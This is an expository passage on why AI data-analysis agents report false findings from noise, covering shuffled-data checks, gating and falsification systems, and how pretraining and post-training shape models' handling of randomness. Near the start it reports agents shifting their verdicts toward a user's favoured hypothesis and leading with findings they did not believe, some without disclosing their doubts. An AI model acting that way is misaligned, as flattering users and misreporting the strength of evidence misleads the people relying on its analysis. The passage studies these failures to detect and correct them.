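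A user's framing can also change the conclusion without changing the analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on an open-ended analysis (Vaughan, 2026, *SocSci-Repro-Bench*). A prompt that favoured the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%, although the statistical analysis stayed the same (Vaughan, 2026, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*). This shift suggests compliance, because a misreading of noise would not depend on what the user hoped for.

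In the trial with no effects, the Claude models mostly stated near the top of their reports that their significant finding failed, so in those reports they supplied a finding they did not endorse. Luna almost never included such a statement. It may have believed its findings, or it may have doubted them and not said so.

The wording of the request also matters, at least for Sonnet 5.5. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding in the minimum-wage data, Sonnet declined to choose on that basis in 97% of its replays, writing in one report that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its multiplier was 1.00, compared with 1.72 for Luna and 1.98 for Sol. Sonnet sometimes identified the famous dataset, but its multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. However, it led with a significant result in 74% of the simulated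 trials, where the prompt requested a compelling and defensible finding. Sonnet can evidently explain why the smallest p-value is misleading, but it doesn't always apply that reasoning. The two tasks also used different data, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference.

A cleaner experiment would use the same null datasets with two prompts, one asking for a compelling finding and the other asking whether the programme had any effect and allowing "no" as an answer. If the false positives mostly disappeared under the second prompt, compliance would explain them. In the number-series test, adding one sentence that allowed the answer "random" made a similar difference for most models. Gunsilius and colleagues did not run the second prompt, so we can't tell how much each of the two causes contributed to their 54% to 98%.

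After each agent has chosen its finding, researchers could also ask it how likely the same analysis is to be significant in a new sample. For the trial with no effects, the right answer is about 5%. An agent that answers 5% has recognized that its finding is noise but reported it as requested, while one that answers 80% has mistaken noise for signal.

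## Testing agents on data with the signal removed

Gunsilius and colleagues could count false findings because they had written the simulation and knew that every true effect was zero. With real data, nobody knows the right answer in advance. An analyst can still create a version of the data with a known answer by destroying the relationship under study, then ask the agent the same question about both versions. If the agent reaches the same conclusion both times, that conclusion did not come from the data.

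This is a form of negative control, which *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes as a check for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold. A placebo group in a drug trial works similarly, because the drug cannot have caused pain relief in someone who took an inert pill.

The simplest way to remove the signal from a table of data is to shuffle each column independently. Suppose each row is a school, with its student–teacher ratio and its average test score. After shuffling, the table contains the same ratios and scores, so their averages and spreads have not changed. But each ratio is now paired with the score of a random school, so any association that remains is due to chance.

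### The Yes check and the Overlap check

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. They used 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent wrote and ran an analysis, then answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). They instructed it in the prompt to answer "no" if the evidence for a relationship was lacking.

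The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with the real data and 100 times with shuffled columns. Every run included one of five changes that should not affect a competent analyst. The researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, swapped the names but left the descriptions intact, opened by stating a firm belief that the answer was yes, or opened by stating a firm belief that it was no. On the real data, the type of change explained less than 6% of the variance in the answers to any question. Most of the variation came from repeating the analysis.

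The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. Software draws 100 answers at random from the 100 given on the real data, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times, and the dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or lower.

The Overlap check compares the answers on real and shuffled data. If f and g are smooth curves fitted to the two sets of answers, the overlap coefficient is

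OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx.

OVL is 0 if the curves never overlap and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if its OVL is below 0.2. Someone guessing from a single answer which version of the data it came from would be wrong at least OVL/2 of the time, so the threshold corresponds to a minimum error rate of 10%.

| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
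| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
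| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkey groups? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
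| Does children's reliance on others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

Five datasets pass both checks and five fail both. The averages on shuffled data are all below 32, so the agent usually gave the right answer when there was nothing to find. But the agent answered "yes" in at least one run on every real dataset, including the six that failed a check, so a user who ran it once could have received a positive answer to any of these questions.

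The schools dataset passes the Yes check but fails the Overlap check. Its 100 answers on real data have a standard deviation of 19.9, so their average has a standard error of 2.0 and lies almost three standard errors above 50. The mortgage answers have a lower average but overlap less with the answers on shuffled data, so the mortgage dataset passes both checks.

The failed check on the schools data shows that a single run is unreliable, which could happen if the answer depends on the choice of controls. Rewolinski and colleagues go further and suggest that the "yes" may not be grounded in the data. But shuffling lowered the average answer by 39 points for schools, compared with 24 for mortgages, so the agent did respond to the data. The shuffled answers had an average of 17.3 and a standard deviation of 11.1, so at most about one in ten of them can be above 50. Most of the overlap between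 the real and shuffled answers must therefore be below 50, where some runs on the real data answered "no".

The Yes check has a different weakness, because its p-value depends on the number of runs. The average for mortgages is 2.1 standard errors above 50 with 100 runs, but would be only about 1 above with 25 runs and the same average and spread. More runs estimate the agent's average answer more precisely, but they add no evidence about mortgages. Five to ten runs were usually enough to reproduce the final classification for eight of the 11 datasets, while the mortgage dataset needed about 100.

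Rewolinski and colleagues also tested the checks on artificial outcomes with a known amount of signal. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the answers generally rose and the overlap shrank, except in two datasets whose questions asked about an effect in the opposite direction. In another test, the comparison data contained a weak signal that explained 1% of the outcome's variance. The football and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks, because they are so large that the agent found even this weak signal significant and answered "yes" to the comparison data too.

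### Why the agent sometimes said yes to noise

Rewolinski and colleagues traced most of the positive answers on shuffled data to two faults. In some runs, the agent misread its own p-values. In the shuffled affairs data, it found that 24.7% of people with children and 25.7% of people without children had had an affair, and two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. It then wrote that the data "provide evidence" that children make affairs less likely, and answered 80. It answered 60 on the shuffled tooth data, although the result closest to significance was that chimpanzees had lost more teeth than humans, the opposite of the claim.

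In other runs, the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. For the question about children's reliance on others, it fitted two models. It found no effect of age in either model and no effect of culture in one of them. In the other, some of the eight sites differed, with a smallest p-value of 0.006, and the agent answered 70. The two models include 16 tests of age or site. If those tests were independent, pure noise would produce at least one p-value of 0.006 or lower about 9% of the time. This is a smaller-scale version of the error in the previous section, but here nobody had asked the agent for a compelling finding.

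The misread p-values also suggest that agents mistake noise for signal rather than merely comply with a request. An agent that calculates a p-value of 0.87 and calls it evidence has misunderstood the result. But compliance may have contributed in some runs, since a fifth of the runs opened with the statement that the answer was yes.

### Self-assessment and human analysts

Asking an agent how stable its conclusion is would take less compute than running it 200 times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second copy of the agent review each finished analysis and estimate how many of 100 reasonable repeats would give a higher answer. They then compared each estimate with the share of other runs that actually gave a higher answer. The rank correlation was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, and the estimates mostly fell between 30 and 70.

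The agent was therefore poor at judging whether its answer was unusually high or low. That is slightly different from judging whether a conclusion is stable. If every run gave an answer between 69 and 71, the conclusion would be stable, but about half of the repeats would be higher than a typical answer. A more direct test would be to ask the agent how often a repeat would change the conclusion from "yes" to "no".

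Rewolinski and colleagues compared the agent with the 29 research teams that had studied red cards in football. Three data scientists scored each team's report on the same scale from 0 to 100. Scores were above 50 for 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs. The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, and the human scores were more spread out. The human teams never analysed shuffled data, so we can't tell whether they would have found fewer patterns in noise than the agent did.

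### What shuffling cannot detect

Shuffling every column also removes the correlations between predictors. In a survey about marriage, it might produce a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years. An agent could notice such rows, and it no longer has to separate predictors that rise and fall together. Gunsilius and colleagues kept their null data more realistic by shuffling only the treatment column in data from two published studies. In data from another, they added a column for an imaginary randomised treatment.

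Neither method can detect confounding, where a third factor creates an association between two variables that don't affect each other. Suppose a disease has no effect on the brain, but one hospital's scanner underestimates brain volume by 100 units. If that hospital scanned 80% of the patients and 20% of the healthy volunteers, the patients' brains will appear 60 units smaller on average. Shuffling removes this difference, just as it would remove a real effect. An agent that answers "yes" on the real data and "no" on the shuffled data therefore passes both checks even though its first answer is wrong.

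Outliers cause a similar problem. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) describes a cancer dataset in which a few extreme points produced a highly significant association between mutation count and the purity of the tumour sample. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers but ran an ordinary regression and reported a false discovery. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant association. Shuffling would move the extreme values into different rows and remove the false association, so the agent's original finding would look real.

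To detect confounding, an analyst needs a negative control that leaves the data intact. In the scanner example, the analyst could test whether the patients also appear to have smaller skulls, which a brain disease in old age should not cause. If they do, the scanner is a more likely explanation than the disease.

Researchers can also plant known faults in the data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 181 life-science tasks that involved checking data or verifying an analysis. Some tasks contained a planted fault, and others were sound versions with the same instructions. The models earned perfect scores in 60.8% of the data-checking evaluations and 34.2% of the verification evaluations. They lost points for rejecting sound data and for noticing a limitation but leaving it out of their conclusions.

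### Taking the reporting decision away from the model

One response to these failures is to train models on statistical tasks with known answers. Miao, Mu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on simulated datasets and rewarded it mainly for reporting a p-value close to the correct one. On 222 difficult tasks with real data, the trained model correctly decided whether to reject the null hypothesis 65.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% before training and 58.3% for GPT-5.4.

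Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, instead let a model propose analyses but not decide which findings to report. The model first turns a question about brain scans into a plan that specifies the effect and its direction, the control variables, the datasets and the number of tests. The system locks the plan before anyone reads the outcomes. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five pass-or-fail rules, which Wei and colleagues call gates.

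| Gate | A claim about a single brain measure passes if |
|---|---|
| Multiple tests | It remains significant after correction for every test declared, logged or run |
| Measured confounds | The analysis includes every recorded site, scanner or software variable associated with the predictor |
| Power | The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60% of 24 reasonable alternative analyses agree |
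| Replication | The effect has the same direction and p < 0.05 in every independent dataset |

A user chooses one of three standards in advance. Screen requires only the gates for multiple tests and confounds, Replicate adds replication, and Full requires all five gates. Because the plan comes before the results, the list of tests cannot depend on the data. That dependence was the main flaw in the corrections agents made for themselves in the employment trial.

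To test the system, Wei and colleagues built 150 claims with deliberate flaws. In 42 of them, the groups being compared came mostly from different scanning sites. Another 42 came from a wide search with no correction, and 42 used shuffled diagnoses. The remaining 24 had too few participants or failed to replicate. The comparison also included 31 claims that the published literature supports and 15 that it doesn't. All methods were given the same evidence, including the association between site and group.

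| Method | Accepted: flawed claims | Accepted: supported claims | Accepted: unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule adapted from the VERITAS system | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| Single GPT-5.5 judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| p < 0.05 in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of three GPT-5.5 reviewers | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
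| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of the flawed claims, compared with 23% to 38% for the other methods. Nearly all of the difference comes from confounding. The other methods accepted 79% to 100% of the claims with mismatched sites. Those claims made up 97% of the flawed claims that the panel accepted and 95% of those that the single judge accepted, so each accepted only one or two of the other 108 flawed claims, which include those with shuffled diagnoses. Given a complete summary of the evidence, GPT-5.5 was good at rejecting noise, but it often failed to reject associations that were real in the data but came from a confounder, even when the evidence included the confounder.

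The design of the test also favours CONFIRM, because Wei and colleagues built most of the flawed claims to violate a particular gate. For example, a claim that omits a known site difference automatically fails the confound gate. On the unsupported claims from the literature, which were not matched to gates in this way, the Full standard did no better than the panel or the simple p-value rule. A claim can also pass all the gates and still be wrong because of a confound that nobody measured.

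Strict gates discard many accepted findings. On a larger set of 51 supported claims, which included patterns across the whole brain, the Full standard withheld 59%. Of those, 87% failed to replicate in the independent data. Some of the published effects may be false or too small to matter, but real effects can also fail to replicate. If an independent dataset has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it will miss one in five by chance, and the gate requires success in every dataset.

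Replication on held-out data is a better test of the gates. Running on its own, CONFIRM confirmed 74 of 289 analysis plans. Of the confirmed claims that Wei and colleagues could test on held-out data, 63% passed the replication gate, compared with 15% of withheld claims. The gates therefore separated stronger findings from weaker ones, although more than a third of the confirmed claims tested failed to replicate.

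### Trying to disprove a finding

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should try to refute a claim before anyone reports it. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to show that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to show that there is no such link. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant association (p = 0.855).

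These results conflict less than the p-values suggest. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. An agent's choice of analysis can therefore produce a null result as easily as a finding, so failing to confirm a claim does not refute it.

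Fa and Culjak propose that every claim produced with an agent's help should come with the best available attempt to break it. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, had already built a system of this kind, called POPPER, with a guaranteed limit on false positives. It works as follows:

1. One agent reads the hypothesis and the column names, but not the data, and proposes something that would have to be true if the hypothesis were false. If a gene does not regulate an immune signal, for example, its activity should not be correlated with that signal's.
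2. A separate model checks that the proposed test is relevant.
3. Another agent runs the test and returns a p-value.
4. Software converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is false, and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
5. The system accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate. Otherwise it proposes another test, up to a fixed limit.

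The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the hypothesis is false, each bet at best breaks even on average, so the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. This limit holds no matter when the gambler decides to stop, so the agent can keep testing without invalidating the result.

Huang and colleagues give an example that tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune signal interleukin-2. They convert each p-value, p, into an e-value of 1/(2√p). The third test gave no p-value, and the published total implies that they treated it as a p-value of 1.

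| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Common genetic variants | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare genetic variants | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

With α at 10%, the product has to reach 10, so the system accepts the hypothesis after the fourth test. The guarantee requires a stricter standard, so a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10 by itself.

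Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of hypotheses on data with shuffled columns across three sets of tasks, close to the 10% limit. It accepted 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that the researchers counted as true. Without the relevance check, the false-positive rate rose to between 13% and 34%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate exceeded the limit on both sets tested, at 23% and 78%, because the guarantee depends on the agent running valid tests. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 36% of the errors that Huang and colleagues analysed.

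The same limit applies to systems that test thousands of hypotheses. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) presents a computer-checked proof that a correction method controls the expected share of reported findings that are false. But if an agent's code accidentally trains a model on its test data, the p-values will be too low and the correction will fail.

POPPER's guarantee also requires that if the main hypothesis is false, nothing the agent tests for is present either. Confounding breaks this condition, because a gene that has no effect on an immune signal may still be correlated with it if something else affects both. Shuffled data contain no confounding, so the measured rates of 8% to 10% don't include this kind of error. Fa and Culjak point out that POPPER has so far only reanalysed existing databases, and they want agents to also design new experiments.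 Switching the gene off in randomly chosen cells would break its link with any outside cause, which no reanalysis of the original data can do.

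## What pretraining teaches a model about noise

An agent that treats a p-value of 0.87 as evidence could have learned to do so in pretraining or in post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token in a vast amount of text from the tokens before it. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. Pretraining is an obvious possible source of the fault because it consists entirely of finding patterns, but the loss it minimizes penalizes false ones.

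### The loss on a fair coin

That quantity is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is the logarithmic scoring rule measured in nats instead of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If a model gives heads a probability of q before every flip of a fair coin, its average loss per flip is

−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q).

For a fair coin, forecasting heads at 50% gives an expected log loss of 0.693 nats, compared with 0.714 at 60% and 1.204 at 90%. In general, if the true distribution is P and the forecast is Q, the expected loss is H(P) + D(P‖Q). H(P) is the entropy of the true distribution, which no forecast can reduce. D(P‖Q) measures the mismatch between P and Q and is zero only when they are equal.

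Training moves the model towards that minimum one token at a time. Each training step raises the logit for heads in proportion to 1 − q after a head and lowers it in proportion to q after a tail. At q = 90%, a head raises the logit by 0.1 units and a tail lowers it by 0.9, so the average change is 0.4 downwards. The changes balance only at q = 50%. Any rule for predicting a flip from earlier flips will fail on half of the new ones on average, so a flexible enough model with unlimited fresh data should learn to give heads a 50% probability on every flip.

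In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to whole answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where it puts 70% of its probability on one answer. It could reduce its loss by lowering that probability to 60% whenever it is 70% confident, which would save 0.023 nats per question if there were only two possible answers. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss, and assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

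Their experiments support that assumption. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. This fits the theory, because a model can't adjust its confidence in an answer it has yet to work out. Calibration also broke down after post-training, which the next section covers.

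Those questions had right answers, so the experiments did not test forecasts of chance events. Ansari comes closer to such a test by reporting the exact probabilities that models give to "random" numbers. Asked for an integer from 1 to 30, the base version of OLMo-2-7B gave its most likely number a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a uniform choice. Only 6.3% of its probability was on the wrong numbers. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had 49.8% on the wrong numbers and chose 17 about 15% of the time. Pretraining can therefore produce a nearly uniform distribution, but it doesn't always do so.

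### Correct odds and false statements

A calibrated base model can still generate false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as an example, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, its best forecast is roughly 1 in 365 for each day. When a prompt calls for a date, sampling from that forecast produces a specific birthday that is almost certainly wrong.

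Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least about the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The bound draws on a classical statistical method that uses the number of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. It assumes a calibrated model, so a less calibrated one could make fewer errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an intervention that deliberately makes a model less calibrated, concentrating probability on well-learned facts to reduce hallucination.

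Birthdays involve missing knowledge rather than chance, but log loss has the same effect in both cases. It rewards a model for assigning the correct probabilities to the possible continuations, and it rewards "there is no way to tell" only to the extent that people write it in that context.

### Three failures with different causes

The log-loss argument holds only when the data is fresh and the model is forecasting the training text. A model can make errors about noise when either condition fails, or when it draws the wrong conclusion from a prompt. These errors can look alike in a single answer, but they have different causes and need different tests.

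| Failure | Where the false pattern comes from | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing noise | A random string that recurred in the training data | The model predicts that string well, but does no better than chance on new strings from the same source |
| Imitating people's errors | Text in which people misjudge or misproduce randomness | The bias appears across fresh prompts, and training on corrected text removes it |
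| Inferring a false rule from a prompt | A chance regularity in the data shown | The supposed rule changes when the prompt contains a different random sample |

### Memorizing random strings

Suppose a randomly generated password file appears on hundreds of websites. When a model first sees the file, the best prediction for each character is a uniform distribution. Later copies contain the same characters, so a model that has memorized them gets a lower loss. The string is still as hard to compress as before, but the model can now predict it.

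*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used such strings to measure how much a model can store. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can encode a string in 500 bits, it must have memorized 204 bits of it, because the strings have no pattern to learn.

Small GPT-style models trained on datasets of different sizes memorized more bits in total as the dataset grew, until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings. Filling the model took extreme repetition, since training lasted for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, and every string in a dataset of 36,000 would have appeared about 57,000 times.

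More recent measurements give similar figures. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained all the parameters of a small pretrained model on random strings and found that it stored 3.95 bits per parameter. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. On 1,024 new random strings, the average saving was below 0.25 bits per string in every run. So the models had stored particular strings without learning anything that helped with new ones.

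That check cannot show whether memorizing made the models worse at forecasting new noise, because Tan and colleagues count any string that takes more than 704 bits, the length under a uniform forecast, as zero bits memorized. A model can do much worse than a uniform forecast. Their small model, pretrained on Wikipedia text with the same 2,048 tokens, needed an average of 1,165 bits per string before any training on random strings, because it still predicted ordinary text. The log-loss argument applies only to kinds of noise that the training data contain.

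### Memorizing and generalizing

Real data usually contain a rule as well as noise, and a model can learn either first during training. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) compared how quickly small transformers learn each. One dataset consisted of division problems modulo a prime number, where results wrap around like hours on a clock. The other had the same number of examples but random answers. Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data a model needed to reach 99% accuracy on new division problems, and how many it needed to reach 99% on the random answers it had trained on.

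Memorization time depended on f, the number of bits in the random answers divided by the model's estimated capacity. It was about

12.1 × e^(11.1f)

passes. A model with ten times the capacity it needed (f = 0.1) would take about 37 passes, while one with twice the capacity (f = 0.5) would take about 3,100. Larger models therefore memorize the same noise much faster.

This affected how the models learned division. Some smaller models had enough capacity to memorize the training problems but learned the rule without doing so first. In larger models, memorization tended to come first, and accuracy on new problems rose only later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which grokking began correlated with the point where the two times were equal, but did not match it exactly.

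A model can reach 99% training accuracy on either dataset, so we can only tell whether there was a rule to learn by testing the model on new problems, as with the regression on pure noise in the first section.

Song and Ye estimated a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their networks had to store answers to given questions, and the networks' design and training differed from those of Morris and colleagues, so neither figure applies to all models.

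### How much noise a large model can store

Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. A random token from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 11 bits. Such a model could memorize some strings that recur often, but it could not store most of the noise in its training data.

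Experiments on ordinary web text show the same pressure. When Morris and colleagues gave models more text than they could memorize, the models stored less about each passage and predicted new text better. They attribute this to full models having to share information between passages, which forces them to learn what the passages have in common. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models also memorized random strings more slowly when their training data included more natural text.

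Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pretrained models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on 8 billion tokens of web text. In separate runs, they made random tokens 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20%. With the simpler of two classifiers, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

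Ru and colleagues' explanation assumes that noise and ordinary text never share the same opening. A model can then use the preceding tokens to identify gibberish and predict it separately, with almost no change to its predictions for ordinary text. The loss on the noise fell very slowly. They attribute this to difficulty in learning the noise distribution, but there was also little to learn. Memorization could have helped, since training passed over the data more than 20 times, but the 5% dataset contained about 6 billion bits of noise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the whole model could have stored only about 7% of that.

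So a model can be pretrained on a lot of noise and still predict ordinary text almost as well. The experiment did not test how such a model responds when asked to explain a random sequence.

### Puzzles with answers and studies with findings

A model can predict its training text perfectly and still be wrong about the world, because people don't write about a random sample of it. For example, the number puzzles people write down nearly always have a solution.

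Suppose 99% of the number series in a model's training text have a rule, and the model can find the rule in 80% of those. When it fails to find one, the probability that a rule exists is 0.198/(0.198 + 0.010), or about 95%. That conclusion is right for puzzles. But if the numbers are laboratory readings, and only half of those follow a rule, the probability after a failed search should be about 17%. A model that applies what it learned from puzzles to laboratory readings will be far too confident that a pattern exists.

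Published research has a similar slant, since journals accept significant results more readily than null ones. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with an 80% chance of detecting each real effect and a 5% false-positive rate. They will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 12.5% of the tests will be significant. If every significant result is published but only a tenth of the others are, 59% of the published tests will be significant. A model trained on these papers would learn that analyses usually produce significant results.

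These selection effects could explain why models invent rules for random series and why data-analysis agents lead with positive findings, but this is a conjecture and the evidence for it is indirect. In Ishikawa and colleagues' number-series test, adding one sentence that allowed the answer "random" changed most models' behaviour. The sentence may have made the prompt less like a puzzle, or the models may simply have followed the new instruction. The agent tested on shuffled data had an average answer on the "no" side for all 11 datasets, so if it expected a positive finding, the data outweighed that expectation in most runs.

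A direct test would pretrain the same model on two versions of a corpus, one with and one without unsolvable puzzles and unpublished null results. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) considered pretraining one model on different corpora to find the source of cognitive biases, but judged it too costly. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction data, and scored the four resulting models on 32 biases, such as framing and anchoring.

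The patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. This suggests that pretraining matters, but OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the experiment doesn't show that the text caused the biases. Many of the biases also appeared only after fine-tuning. For example, T5's tendency to judge valid arguments by whether their conclusions are believable rose from −0.03 to 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues infer that fine-tuning brings out a latent bias. Their comparison covers the overall pattern of biases, so it doesn't show where errors about randomness come from.

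### Whether models copy people's errors

Imitation is the most common explanation for models' favourite numbers. Coronado-Blázquez attributes them to human biases in the training data, citing differences between models and between prompt languages. Imitation would produce such differences, but so could differences in post-training or in how models divide text into tokens.

The frequency of digits in text is easier to measure. Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew in the training text of the OLMo models. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used every digit equally often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B produced, instead of 10%, and the skew was stronger in the first wrong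 digit of its incorrect answers.

Disabling a small set of neurons that favoured particular digits partly reduced the bias toward small digits, so those neurons help to cause it. But Shao and colleagues did not retrain a model on text with different digit frequencies, so the evidence linking the neurons' preferences to the training text is still correlational. Favouring small digits is also reasonable for numbers in general, because small digits are more common, and it causes errors only on problems designed so that they are not.

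Digit frequencies cannot explain models' favourite random numbers. If models copied those frequencies, they would choose 1 often. Ansari found that, depending on the range, base models chose 1 only 32% to 60% as often as they chose each number between the endpoints on average.

Avoiding the ends of the range matches one account of how people choose, but other parts of the imitation explanation fit less well. If instruction-tuned models' avoidance of round numbers came directly from pretraining text, base models should avoid them too. Instead, they chose multiples of 10 about as often as a uniform choice would. Ansari's prompt for base models contained two worked examples, with 4 and 9 as the "random" numbers. These may have discouraged answers at the ends of the range, but they can't explain how often base models chose round numbers.

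Models have few coin-flip sequences to copy. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents from each of two common training sources, the web collection C4 and Wikipedia, and found no sequence of ten or more flips. A search of 115,000 documents from a statistics forum turned up 13 genuine examples totaling 161 flips. The models also alternated most when the prompt described assigning patients to treatment and control groups. Llama 3.1 switched groups 80% of the time with that prompt, even though two-way sequences in clinical text switched only about 33% of the time.

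Models may still have learned the bias from descriptions of randomness, such as advice that a random sequence should look mixed. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suggest that the bias comes from a broader idea of binary randomness that the models learned. But they tested chat models, so we can't tell from their results whether pretraining or post-training produced that idea.

### Rules inferred from the prompt

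A model with no stored bias could still infer a false rule from the data in its prompt. Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave models the first 4 or 10 flips of a sequence and asked for the rest. The continuations matched the original flips only about half the time, as expected by chance, so the models were not reproducing memorized sequences. But for every model except GPT-3.5, pairs such as HT and HH appeared about as often in the continuations as in the original sequences.

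Copying the local pattern is usually a good way to predict text. If an unusual surname follows a first name once in a document, it will probably do so again, and a model that expects it will have a lower log loss. With coin flips, the same habit leads a model to predict from patterns that arose by chance. Suppose ten flips of a fair coin switch sides seven times out of a possible nine. An observer who considered every switching rate equally likely beforehand would give the next switch a probability of 8/11, or 73%. That forecast has an average loss of 0.809 nats, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 50%. If the observer then commits to a single rule, as GPT-3.5 appeared to do with patterned sequences, the loss can be much larger.

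In principle, pretraining on enough records of fair coin flips would correct this by teaching the model to ignore earlier flips. But the correction may be too weak to matter in practice, because the error adds so little to the total training loss. If a model assigned 90% probability to one side on all 161 flips from the statistics forum, its loss would be about 82 nats higher than if it had assigned 50%. At two to three nats per token, a few dozen tokens of ordinary text add about the same amount.

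Ru and colleagues' results suggest that adding many labelled records of coins, dice and other chance processes to the training text would do little harm to ordinary predictions, since even 5% pure noise raised the loss by only 0.2%. No one has tested whether a model trained on such records would also respond that it had found no rule.

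## How post-training rewards overconfidence and how that can be corrected

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on short answers and that post-training broke this calibration. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and those that earn a higher reward become more likely. Giving a model the same request before and after these stages is the simplest way to see how they affect random choices.

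### The same model before and after

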